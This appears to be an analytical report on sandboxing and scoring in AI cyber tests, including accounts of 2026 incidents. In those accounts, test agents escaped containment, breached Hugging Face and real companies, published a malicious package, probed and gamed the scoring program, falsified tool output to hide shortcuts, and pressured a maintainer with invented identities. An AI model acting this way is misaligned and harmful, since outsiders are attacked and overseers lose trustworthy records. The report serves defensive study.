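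A sink server is the simplest kind of simulated service. More elaborate ones imitate a mail server, a website or a whole machine. The gateway in Vrable and colleagues' system could send an outgoing attack back into the laboratory, where a virtual machine took the intended victim's address. This let them watch a worm (a program that spreads by itself) move between machines in the laboratory without infecting machines outside it.

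The same technique could mix infections. If two worms entered the laboratory from different outside computers, each could infect the machine that held the other. One worm could then travel back to a computer that had previously had only the other worm. To prevent this, Vrable and colleagues gave each infection its own set of virtual addresses. Their system also let researchers mix selected infections on purpose, because complete separation would hide interactions between worms. Nimda, for example, used an opening that an earlier worm, Code Red II, had left behind.

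A laboratory starts every run from the same clean image, a saved copy of a whole system, and deletes or restores the machine afterwards. Virtual machines make this quick, but some malware stops when it detects a virtual machine, so GQ also had a group of physical computers that could restart and reinstall their systems automatically. Restoring a computer over the network took about six minutes, or ten hours for 100 samples on one machine (calculated). Copying the image from a hidden part of the computer's own disk took about ten minutes, but this method let the laboratory restore all the physical machines at once.

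A clean image should contain no real credentials, such as passwords and access keys, so that a program can't steal them. Invented accounts are enough for most tests. An agent test needs at least one real key to reach the model, and the safest place for that key is outside the sandbox. In the system that METR's current guide describes, a trusted program outside the agent's environment makes every call to the model. That program uses a temporary pass to an intermediary instead of the model provider's own key.

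Records should also be kept outside the machine under test, since a program that gains control of the machine may be able to alter them. Rossow and colleagues recommend that monitoring software have higher privileges than the malware, and they could confirm that it did for 75% of the papers in their survey. GQ recorded network traffic inside the laboratory and at its link to the internet. It also produced hourly and daily reports of how many connections the gateway allowed, diverted or changed. An unusually high number of allowed connections might indicate a mistake in the rules. The system also checked whether the laboratory's addresses appeared on public blocklists, which could reveal a leak that its own records had missed.

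Stored samples need protection even when nothing is running. Laboratories commonly keep them in encrypted archives, away from ordinary work files, and limit and record who opens them. At GQ, a clean machine requested its sample only on its first start, and the report identified the sample by its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. Hashes let other researchers check that they have the same file without anyone publishing the code. But only 11% of the papers in the 2012 survey listed which samples were run and when. An offensive program written by a language model in a test needs the same care if it passes every check, because it is then working malware.

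### Sandboxes for generated code

For HumanEval in 2021, Chen and colleagues had to run many short Python programs that no person had read. They distrusted the code partly because Codex was trained on public code, some of it malicious, and partly because generated programs are often wrong. OpenAI's systems already ran on Kubernetes, software that manages large numbers of containers. The team considered ordinary containers too weak because they can share the host's resources, so they put gVisor between the containers and the host. Firewall rules also protected neighbouring machines by blocking all incoming and outgoing connections except those that controlled the experiment.

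This early design suited HumanEval, whose exercises are small functions that don't need internet access. An agent that works on a simulated network needs several machines and many rounds of commands. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, published in August 2025, describes tools for such tests that extend Inspect, the institute's free software for testing models. The model and Inspect both stay outside the sandbox. When the model issues a command, Inspect sends it into the sandbox and returns the output.

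Keeping Inspect outside the sandbox makes it harder for an agent to interfere with the test, but output from the sandbox still reaches Inspect. AISI acknowledges that a future agent might use that output to attack Inspect's code. In 2025, the institute's main concern was accidental damage to its systems. It was also running more tests that challenged agents to escape, and studying defences against models that might attack a sandbox on their own initiative.

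The toolkit supports sandboxes built with Docker Compose for small groups of containers, Kubernetes for larger and more complex sets, and Proxmox for virtual machines in high-risk tests. AISI advises testers to consider separately which tools a model may use, how the host is protected, and what network access is allowed. This is more useful than a single safety level because a model that can only search a set of documents may need little protection for the host, while one that writes exploits may need a virtual machine and no internet access.

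Before releasing the toolkit, AISI had helped METR, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the non-profit Apollo Research adopt parts of it. UK AISI's *Inspect Extensions* now lists further sandbox options, including virtual machines on Amazon's cloud. UK AISI's *Sandboxes* also lists a "local" option, which runs a model's commands in the same file system as the test and so is safe only inside another sandbox.

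METR's guide for high-risk tests also guards against mistakes by the person who writes a task. A task cannot give itself internet access. If it requests access that the settings for the whole set of tests do not allow, METR's system will not run it. An agent with internet access still cannot reach the other machines that run the tests. A tester can also disconnect the scoring program or the hidden tests from the network, which protects the answers even if the agent is free to explore.

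### Testing the sandbox

Rabin and colleagues noticed that some researchers ran generated code on their laptops, perhaps because of deadlines, while others used a remote system without knowing how its administrators had set it up. SandboxEval lets both groups test their setups with 51 short Python programs, which try actions that untrusted code might attempt and record whether each one was allowed. They tried it on Dyff, a free platform for testing AI systems that already used gVisor, limited user rights, default-deny networking, time limits and read-only copies of its data.

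| What the checks attempt | Number of checks | Result on Dyff |
|---|---|---|
| Read information about the system, folders and files | 19 | Mostly allowed, but not details of sensors, other users or their processes |
| Change files or the rights to use them | 17 | Changes possible in only two areas, for temporary files and process information |
| Communicate with the outside | 8 | All denied |
| Carry out dangerous operations, such as filling the disk | 7 | All denied |

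Most of the readable information described only the container and was of little use against the host. The exception was a list of environment variables, the settings that the system passes to a program. Some held keys, network addresses or hashes, an exposure that the platform's strong outer layers would not have fixed. Rabin and colleagues do not report that anyone could have used these values in an attack, but the finding led to a review of whether untrusted code needed to see them.

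SandboxEval also ran checks on a research laptop, where every route to the outside worked and so did the attempt to shut the machine down. It records an action as denied whenever the program testing it fails to return the expected result, so a badly written check could make a weak sandbox look secure. Since the same checks succeeded on the laptop, the sandbox probably caused the failures on Dyff.

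The evidence is weaker for some of the dangerous operations. To avoid real damage, Rabin and colleagues often checked whether an action seemed possible instead of carrying it out. For example, they took a blocked network connection as a sign that an attempt to flood a website would also fail. They acknowledge that these substitutes aren't conclusive and that the suite doesn't cover every attack. The suite mainly finds settings that give a program too much access, so a sandbox could pass all 51 checks and still have an undiscovered flaw in its kernel.

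Such checks are most useful if testers repeat them after every change to the laboratory. Models can now help with them. In July 2026, AISI published a case study in which its engineers used frontier models to look for misconfigurations in its research platform.

### How isolation changes the score

A correct program can fail in a sandbox that lacks something the program needs. Many Python programs use packages (collections of ready-made code), and default-deny networking stops them from downloading missing ones. Suppose that 40% of a model's programs for a task are correct, but half of these need a package that isn't in the sandbox. The measured pass@1 falls from 40% to 20%, and pass@5 falls from 92% to 67%. If every correct program needs the package, the score is zero for any k, the same as for a model that can't do the task.

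Error messages can help testers separate the model's faults from the laboratory's. When Rabin and colleagues had three Code Llama models write checks for SandboxEval, many of the programs did not load the packages they used, which is the model's mistake. If a program correctly requests a package but cannot find it, the fault is in the set-up, unless the task description listed the available packages. Testers can avoid most set-up faults like this by first running a known correct solution in the finished sandbox. They can also install the packages in advance or, as METR's guide allows, open a connection only to a named package site.

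Simulated services can distort a result in either direction. While collecting spam, Kreibich and colleagues noticed that some programs connected to the laboratory's mail server many times but delivered no messages. The server enforced the official rules for email too strictly, and the programs broke those rules in small ways, such as in how they wrote an address, so they never got as far as sending the text. Real mail servers are more tolerant. A test that counted delivered messages would have failed working programs, while one that counted connections would have passed them without checking whether they could deliver anything.

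A simulated service can also make the test too easy. If a substitute server accepts every password, an attack that guesses badly will pass. The server's replies can also change how a working program behaves. Rossow and colleagues saw spam programs stop when a local server accepted all their mail. Real servers would avoid some of these problems but make the test harder to repeat. Graziano, Leita and Balzarotti point out in *Towards Network Containment in Malware Analysis Systems* that the state of an outside server affects how malware runs, and the laboratory has no control over it. The same program could pass one day and fail the next because someone switched the server off.

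Time limits matter most for programs that start slowly. In early 2006, GQ captured 66 different worms and measured how long each took to infect the next machine. The fastest needed about four seconds and the slowest more than seven minutes. Nine types took more than three minutes on average, so a laboratory with a three-minute limit might have recorded them as inactive. Stronger isolation leaves less usable time within a fixed limit, because the program may run more slowly or have to wait for a virtual machine to start. Testers should report time-outs separately and rerun some of them with a longer limit.

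Inactivity can have other causes. Rossow and colleagues ran 10,670 malware samples and stopped any that had not used the network within 15 minutes. Only 39.7% used it. The others may have been broken, slow to start or harmless files submitted by mistake. Some of the samples that did use the network contacted an internet address that defenders had taken over, so their recorded behaviour may not have been typical. An inactive run doesn't show what a program would have done on a victim's computer with a working controller. Similarly, a generated program that does nothing in a sandbox may work elsewhere.

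Files left over from earlier runs can make a score too low or too high. In the file-listing test, the folder should contain three text files. If an earlier sample left a fourth, a correct function returns four names and fails. If the test instead checks whether a program has written its list to a file, a program that does nothing can pass because an old copy of that file is still there. Separate sessions do not always isolate files. Rabin and colleagues cite a study of an OpenAI service in which one session could read files that a user had uploaded in another.

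An agent's attempt can leave behind an account with extra rights or a half-finished attack. This gives the next attempt a head start, so the attempts are no longer independent, as pass@k requires them to be. The best protection is to restore the clean image after every attempt. When that is too slow, a tester can periodically run a known correct program and a known wrong one during the batch. If either verdict changes, the samples run since the last good check need to be rerun on a clean machine.

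## Tests that reached real systems, 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI each discovered that agents in their cyber tests had acted against real organisations or people. All three had switched off the models' cyber filters, so only containment and any caution the models had learned in training protected outsiders. OpenAI's containment had a software flaw, Anthropic's supposedly offline environment had a working internet connection, and AISI had deliberately left internet access on.

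### A flaw in a permitted connection

OpenAI used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to turn known flaws into working exploits, to test GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it did not intend to release. Each agent worked in its own container with no direct access to the internet, but the containers could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. This service had flaws that gave agents a route to the internet, and agents could leave messages in it. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, shows that the design relied on the service only delivering packages and on the agents that shared it staying unaware of each other.

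Signs of trouble appeared well before the attack. Agents began leaving notes for each other in May, during training, and by May 26 some had reached the internet through the service. An internal team noticed some of this. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised them that they did not need to stop the run. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the service, and OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator rights over it. The company rebuilt the service, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed cyber tests on July 7. Agents reached the internet again within about a day.

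Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran code on 41 of the production "workers" that process datasets for Hugging Face. They copied four private code repositories and gained administrator control of a group of machines. They also misused an account and an application that belonged to customers of two other companies.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first and announced it on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, OpenAI received an alert about different activity on its own systems. While investigating, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. OpenAI therefore connected its agents to the attack a week after it had ended.

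### An environment that was supposed to be offline

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. All six were capture-the-flag tests in environments run by Irregular, a security-testing company. The models' instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the machines were online, so the models did not have to break through any boundary to reach the internet.

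In one test, the fictional target's name matched a real company's web address. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target in four runs and attacked the real company instead, gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. One of them belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the model used that company's credentials to enter more of its systems. In the third test, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

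The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real in all four runs and continued. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Only the research model, the newest of the three, stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic suggests that newer models may behave better but wants more tests before drawing that conclusion. Each model took a different test, which could also explain the difference.

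The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not detected the intrusions. PyPI's security systems had removed the package automatically, but nobody had traced it to an AI test. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on July 23, the day its review began.

### Internet access left on by design

AISI ran its agents in virtual machines isolated from the rest of its network. This isolation held, and no agent tried to break out. But AISI had allowed the agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools, and had not expected them to use it against real people. AISI acknowledges that it accepted the risk for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

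AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions outside the scope of the test in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs went out of scope, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (calculated). The gap may exaggerate the difference between the models, because one out-of-scope run could lead to others. One agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used.

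In the most serious case, the agent tried to put malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities to pressure one of the maintainers, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

The out-of-scope activity began on July 25. On July 28, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitor dedicated to watching the test in real time, which helps explain why detection took three days.

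### What the scores no longer measured

An agent that searches for the answers or for details of the scoring may pass or fail for reasons unrelated to its skill at writing exploits.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the attack on Hugging Face seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring program worked. OpenAI gives a somewhat different account, describing the agents as trying to find solutions online. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package service, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

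Within hours of making contact, the agents could work out the correct flag for any of their tasks. They did not think this was enough, because the published description of ExploitGym includes a check on how an agent obtained its flag. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's version had no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting a flag it had worked out. The agents' belief that the check existed may have kept false passes out of the score, but it was also why they studied the scoring program.

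The contact between agents also made their runs useless as samples for pass@k, which must be independent. Some agents with the same task formed teams, which could pass where no member would have passed alone. Others risked their own tasks to try out ideas for the group, and several crashed or ended their runs this way. A harness would record those runs as failures, even if the agent could have solved the task.

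OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 were at most about 6% of the total (calculated), but they were concentrated on the hardest tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model at OpenAI, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one (calculated). The average score may have changed little, but a first success on one of the 198 would be among the most important results the test could produce, and testers could not have trusted it without examining the run closely.

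The figure of 198 also helps to interpret older ExploitGym scores. If the other 700 tasks are all possible, Claude Mythos Preview's 157 passes are 22% of them, compared with 17.5% of the full set (calculated). Some of the 700 may not belong in that group, though, because a test that checks only the flag also accepts a solution that uses a different flaw than the intended one.

OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the exchange of messages when it let them reason for longer. A higher token limit gives an agent more time both to solve the task and to look for a way out of the test environment.

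Reading the records is the usual way to catch cheating, but some of these records had been altered. The agents wanted to hide their shortcuts from the scoring program, and Wijk and colleagues found false tool output in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7%. In one, a command that should have printed a certain word appears to have printed another. All the alterations they found were small trials, though they may have missed subtler ones. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the outside investigators' account is more specific. Their work was easier because the agents discussed their plans openly in their written reasoning, which they did not seem to expect anyone to check.

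The other incidents affected measurement more simply. An attack on a real company reveals something about a model's ability, but it can't count towards a score for breaking into the simulated one. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution, so failure in those runs is weak evidence that the model lacked the skill.

### Searching old records

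Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs in which the company thought Claude could have obtained internet access. The six runs it found are about one in 23,500 (calculated). Most of Anthropic's cyber tests have no internet connection, so this rate is not the chance that a model with an open connection will attack an outsider.

The review also missed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set of tests that had also been online and that included this incident. Staff noticed the omission in August while collecting transcripts for METR.

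Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding all four is a useful check, but four cases are too few to show what share of incidents the search misses. A search that catches only 47% of incidents would find all four about 5% of the time (calculated). Anthropic also knew about these cases before it began the wider search, so they were not a blind test. Testers could get a better estimate by planting invented incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

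Such a review can find commands, addresses and reasoning that the harness recorded. It can easily miss activity that the harness didn't record or that an agent disguised, and it may not reveal what happened on the outside machine. It also comes too late to prevent harm, and the January incident went undetected for about seven months.

The number of incidents is also a poor measure of how often containment failed. All four occurred in tests from the same partner, where a misconfiguration had left machines online. Checking the network connection before the tests began might have prevented all four. Each transcript search could find only the runs in which a model had used the connection.

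### Pauses and new testing rules

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on July 20. By July 23, it had shut down all the work it had identified that used the research model's family. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. Lower-risk cyber tests did not resume automatically. OpenAI now decides on each type of work separately and sets conditions for network access, monitoring and review.

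OpenAI also removed the package service from the environment where the tests had run. High-risk code must now run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, so that a flaw in one layer should not be enough to let the code reach the internet. Other models monitor the agents' reasoning and actions, and should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

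OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company made this claim already knowing what the monitor had to find. Staff also received an alert two weeks before the breach and let the run continue, so the rule about pausing may matter more than an earlier alert.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company built to detect attempts to escape a test or unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also checked recent internal tests of unreleased models and found various misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

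Offensive tests often include searching a network for weaknesses, so a false alarm from a classifier like this could make a valid attempt count as a failure. Testers should count blocked runs separately, as they do refusals.

AISI now requires a specific reason for giving agents internet access. It is adding finer network controls to its cyber ranges, along with monitoring that can block an action during a run. It is also adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. These checks seem particularly worthwhile because many of the agents went out of scope after the intended route had failed or appeared to be closed. This happened in the unsolved ExploitGym tasks, some of AISI's runs and two of the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July. Solvable tasks won't remove the problem, though, since some of AISI's agents had the instructions they needed and still went out of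 scope.

METR wants developers to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigation at OpenAI shows how hard it is to do this independently. Wijk and colleagues spent six days there. OpenAI gave them the transcripts and messages but set the scope, which excluded the company's response to the incident and the earlier activity in training. The investigators could not question the research model, and they had too many long transcripts to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack.

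In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR researchers the same level of access as employees. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomes the step but argues that six people cannot audit a whole laboratory. It is still a large change from the earlier terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers expect different terms in future.

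### Ordinary mistakes or outdated isolation

Anthropic considers its July incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models don't behave as their developers intend. There is a good case for that view, because a default-deny network rule, which malware laboratories used long before 2026, would have prevented both Anthropic's incidents and AISI's. Human decisions also mattered at OpenAI. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises warnings that staff missed and gaps in monitoring.

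Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) takes the opposite view, that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside a test and that better security controls alone won't solve the problem. The strongest evidence is how quickly OpenAI's agents found new flaws after the company rebuilt the package service. OpenAI concludes that testers should not assume that any single control is fully robust.

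In the OpenAI incident, Hugging Face detected and announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. This makes a publicity stunt hard to believe, although some commentators suspected one, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

Most of the evidence that older standards are inadequate comes from OpenAI. Like the design Kreibich and colleagues used for botnets, OpenAI's test design left a narrow connection open. That was reasonable for malware that used the connection in a fixed way, but it is much less safe when hundreds of agents can study the service at the other end and share what they find.

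More capable agents also make ordinary setup mistakes more dangerous. A stronger model may find an open connection that might do no harm in a test of a weaker model, and use it to attack an outside company. Testers could measure this by running older and newer models in a sealed copy of Anthropic's faulty environment, with simulated companies in place of real ones.

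## A 2026 study of small models writing malware

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on advanced models on OpenAI's own systems. Hortea and colleagues asked whether a model small enough to fit inside malware could write working offensive code. Malware that relies on a large commercial model has to contact it over the internet, where defenders may notice or block the traffic. A model stored in the malware would not need that connection, but it would have far fewer parameters.

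### Seven models and two tasks

Two of the seven models are Pythia models with 70 and 160 million parameters, which were not trained to follow instructions. Two are SmolLM2 models with 135 and 360 million parameters, which are general models trained to follow instructions. Two are Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which specialise in code. The last is an experimental model with about 20 million parameters, trained only on Lua, a small programming language.

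One task was to write a function that lists a folder's contents. The other was to write a remote-access program, which waits for a connection, runs the commands it receives and sends back the output. Administrators use similar software, but an intruder can leave one on a machine as a back door. The models had to do each task in both Python and Lua. Lua is much rarer in training data, so Hortea and colleagues used it to check whether success in Python reflected programming skill or familiarity with the language.

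The researchers described each task in three ways, which the paper calls basic, constrained and algorithmic. The basic description stated the goal, the constrained one added rules about which methods the program must or must not use, and the algorithmic one set out the procedure in numbered steps. They also varied whether the request included examples and whether it asked the model to reason first. This gives up to 336 combinations of model, task, language and request (calculated), each with ten samples in each of ten runs. They calculated pass@k for k of 1, 3 and 5, and their main tables give pass@1 and pass@5.

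Hortea and colleagues imagine malware that carries its own tests, so it can pick out a program that works and try again after a failure.

### What the four checks can get wrong

The harness applies four checks in order and stops at the first failure. The syntax check uses the language's own parser, so it detects grammatical errors reliably. It accepts a program that refers to something that doesn't exist, which a later check has to catch. It can also reject a good program if the harness leaves a sentence of explanation attached to the code. Replies are limited to 1,024 tokens, and a program cut off by that limit will usually fail the syntax check too.

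Next, the harness checks that the function has the expected name and inputs. It passes an empty function with the right name but fails a working function with a slightly different one, although a person could correct the name in seconds.

The check for required elements looks for particular commands or libraries in the code. A program can pass by including a command it never uses, as long as the command isn't in a comment, but it fails if it does the job another way. This matters most under the restricted description, which required a particular method. A model that instead listed the folder in the usual way could score zero with a function that works.

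The last check runs the program. For file listing, the test creates a folder with one file and one subfolder, calls the function and checks that both names appear in the result. A function that also returned invented names would pass. Hortea and colleagues chose this task partly to test whether models can write code that searches inside subfolders. But the subfolder in their test is empty, so a function that never looks inside it would also pass.

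If the test wrongly fails a function, the most likely reason is the format of the function's answer. Many ordinary programs list each file by its full path, which includes the folders above it. According to the outline in the paper's appendix, the test looks for the file name alone in the list. If it compares whole entries, a function that returns full paths fails even though it found every file.

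For the remote-access task, the harness starts the program, connects to it from the same machine, sends a harmless command that prints a known phrase, and checks whether the reply contains that phrase. Because the command itself contains the phrase, a program that only returns whatever it receives, a standard beginner's exercise, would pass without running the command. The check for required elements makes this less likely but can't rule it out. The test will also fail a correct program that starts too slowly.

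The task is meant to represent persistence, an intruder's ability to keep access to a machine. The test makes a single connection shortly after the program starts, so it doesn't show whether the program would accept a second connection or still be there after a restart.

### The passes behind the percentages

The baseline uses the plain description, with no examples or request to reason. The passes in this table are calculated from the published averages. The figure after ± is the standard deviation, which measures how much the ten runs differed.

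| Task and model | Python: passes in 100 | Python: pass@5 | Lua: passes in 100 | Lua: pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File listing, Qwen 1.5B | 18 | 72.2 ± 11.7% | 6 | 30.0 ± 25.8% |
| File listing, Qwen 0.5B | 25 | 81.2 ± 17.6% | 0 | 0% |
| File listing, SmolLM2 360M | 14 | 53.9 ± 33.1% | 0 | 0% |
| Remote access, Qwen 1.5B | 1 | 5.0 ± 15.8% | 0 | 0% |
| Remote access, Qwen 0.5B | 5 | 19.2 ± 32.9% | 0 | 0% |
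| Remote access, SmolLM2 360M | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The four models with fewer than 300 million parameters never passed either task in either language.

Readers can recover the counts because a run of ten samples can produce only seven values of pass@5. Zero passes give 0%, one gives 50%, two give 77.8%, three give 91.7%, four give 97.6%, five give 99.6%, and six or more give 100%. An average of 72.2% with a spread of 11.7 fits eight runs with two passes and two runs with one. An average of 30.0% with a spread of 25.8 fits six runs with one pass and four with none.

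Some of the results rest on very few working programs. The pass@5 of 5.0% for remote access comes from one working program in 100, which is compatible with a true pass@5 anywhere from about 0.1% to 24% (calculated with the Clopper–Pearson method). The smaller Qwen model did better on that task, with five passes to one, but if the two models were equally good at it, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 21% of the time (calculated).

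The paper's abstract reports a pass@5 of 100% ± 0 for the larger Qwen model on file listing in both languages, with the stepwise description and examples. A run of ten samples gets a pass@5 of 100% whether six programs pass or all ten do, so up to 40 of the 100 programs could have failed.

### When a whole run fails

With the stepwise description, the larger Qwen model wrote a passing remote-access program in Lua 74 times in 100. Its pass@5 was 90.0 ± 31.6%. That range extends to 121.6%, above the maximum possible score, which suggests that the results are lopsided. They are consistent with nine runs at or very near 100% and one run with no passes.

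If each program had an independent 74% chance of passing, the probability of any of the ten runs containing ten failures would be about one in 70,000 (calculated). The ten programs in the bad run therefore almost certainly failed for a shared reason. Results in the other nine runs vary about as much as they would if each program passed or failed independently.

The shared cause could be the model's sampling, since each run used its own fixed random seed. It could also be the laboratory, where every remote-access program has to listen on the same port of the test machine, so one program left running could stop all the later ones from starting.

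Two related results make the laboratory a plausible cause of the bad run. When the request also asked the model to reason first, pass@5 was 89.4 ± 31.4%, which again means one run with no passes. When the request included examples instead, pass@5 was 99.2 ± 2.6%, which is consistent with one run with three passes and nine with at least six. So three different requests for the same program each had one unusually bad run. If it was the same run each time, something in its set-up was probably the cause. The published averages don't show which runs were bad, but the original logs should.

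This dependence undermines the pass@k formula, which multiplies the chances of failure as if the attempts were independent. Treating the 100 programs, 74 of which passed, as one pool gives a pass@5 of 99.9% (calculated). Averaging the ten runs, as Hortea and colleagues did, gives 90.0%. The 90.0% figure better fits someone who makes all five attempts in one session, while 99.9% better fits someone who makes each attempt in a separate session. If a leftover program caused the bad run, neither figure fairly measures the model, which passed 82% of the time in the other nine runs (calculated).

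The dependence also leaves the study with ten observations instead of 100 for estimating how often a whole run fails. One bad run in ten is compatible with a true failure rate from less than 1% to about 45% (calculated).

The baseline hints at the opposite problem. The larger Qwen model's 18 passes in Python were spread as evenly across the ten runs as 18 passes can be. Independent draws would be that even about once in 400 times (calculated). The paper reports so many results that one may well look this regular by chance. Still, it would be worth checking whether the random starting points produced ten separate sets of programs.

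### Three descriptions of one task

On file listing in Python, the larger Qwen model's pass@5 was 72.2% with the plain description, 0% with the restricted one and 99.8% with the stepwise one. The model, tests and number of samples were the same for all three. This table gives the passes in 100 for each description, again calculated from the published averages.

| Task, language and model | Plain | Restricted | Stepwise |
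|---|---|---|---|
| File listing, Python, Qwen 1.5B | 18 | 0 | 72 |
| File listing, Python, Qwen 0.5B | 25 | 3 | 4 |
| File listing, Python, SmolLM2 360M | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| File listing, Lua, Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 1 | 36 |
| Remote access, Python, Qwen 1.5B | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Remote access, Python, Qwen 0.5B | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Remote access, Lua, Qwen 1.5B | 0 | 0 | 74 |

The description also changes which model is best. The smaller Qwen model led on both Python tasks with the plain description but was far behind with the stepwise one. Hortea and colleagues suggest that a long procedure overloads the smaller models, while the larger one can use it.

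The table also contains an exception to the paper's conclusion that Lua is the harder language for small models. With the stepwise description, the remote-access program worked 74 times in Lua and 12 times in Python. Part of that gap may come from the tests, which run differently in the two languages.

An appendix describes the stepwise wording as an accidental way around the model's safety training, because the score jumped from 0 to 74. The study didn't count refusals separately, so it can't show this. The same wording raised the score on file listing in Python from 18 to 72, and a model is unlikely to refuse that task. Clearer instructions would explain both increases.

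### Whether a detailed description tests the same ability

Given a plain description, the model has to choose a method, write the code and infer what form the answer should take. A stepwise description specifies the method and often the form of the answer, so the model mostly has to translate English into code, which still takes skill, but a narrower one.

For file listing, the restricted and stepwise descriptions called for the same indirect method, but only the stepwise one explained how to carry it out. Their comparison is therefore the cleanest in the study. The larger Qwen model had 0 passes with the restricted description and 72 with the stepwise one. The comparison between the plain and restricted descriptions is less clean because they differ in method as well as in the amount of detail.

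Research on ordinary programming has found similar effects. For *More Than a Score*, Zi, Menon and Guha (2025) wrote 41 descriptions of each exercise, ranging from only the function's name and inputs to a full account of the solution. On HumanEval, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's pass@1 rose from 28% with no description to 80% with a 50-word summary, and detail beyond about 100 words added little. On a harder set of parallel computing exercises, the model's score rose from 67% with the original wording to 97% with the fullest description. The most useful details were the exact form of inputs and outputs, the treatment of unusual cases and a breakdown into steps.

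The study's design produced some of that gain. Zi and colleagues gave another model the correct solutions and had it write the fullest descriptions, then rewrote any that left the 14-billion-parameter model with a pass rate below 80%. A high score with such a description shows that the model can follow it, but is weaker evidence of what the model could have worked out alone.

A more detailed prompt doesn't always produce better code. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) tested ten models on easy and difficult exercises, and it gives an example in which a complete description led to wrong code and a vaguer one led to correct code.

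The baseline in the malware study probably understates what the larger Qwen model can do. Zi and colleagues report that the model solves 65.9% of the HumanEval exercises on its first attempt, yet it passed only 18% of the time when asked for a function that lists a folder. When Hortea and colleagues added examples to the plain description, its pass@5 in Python rose from 72.2% to 100%, though the request still contained no steps. The examples were pairs of inputs and outputs, so they may have helped mainly by showing what form of answer the test would accept. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same change lowered pass@5 in Lua from 30% to zero.

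The right description depends on who would write it. If malware has a built-in model, the attacker prepares the request in advance, so a stepwise description is realistic. But then a person has already done the planning, and for a task this small the plan is not much shorter than the program. With the stepwise description and examples, the larger Qwen model's ten Lua programs for file listing averaged 749 tokens in total, or about 75 each (calculated). In that case, the model mostly adds variety to the code, which two of the same researchers had measured in another study in May 2026.

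Hortea and colleagues wrote one stepwise description per task and acknowledge that a different breakdown could give different results. Testing several descriptions at each level of detail, as Zi and colleagues did, would show how much of the change comes from the level of detail and how much from the particular description used.

The researchers also tried giving the steps one at a time, over several turns. For the larger Qwen model, this raised pass@1 on file listing in Lua from 36% to 71% but lowered pass@5 on remote access in Lua from 90% to zero. In another experiment, the harness returned error messages and let the model correct its code up to ten times. This helped the larger Qwen model and did little for the others. The corrected programs are not independent attempts, so these results are not comparable with pass@k.

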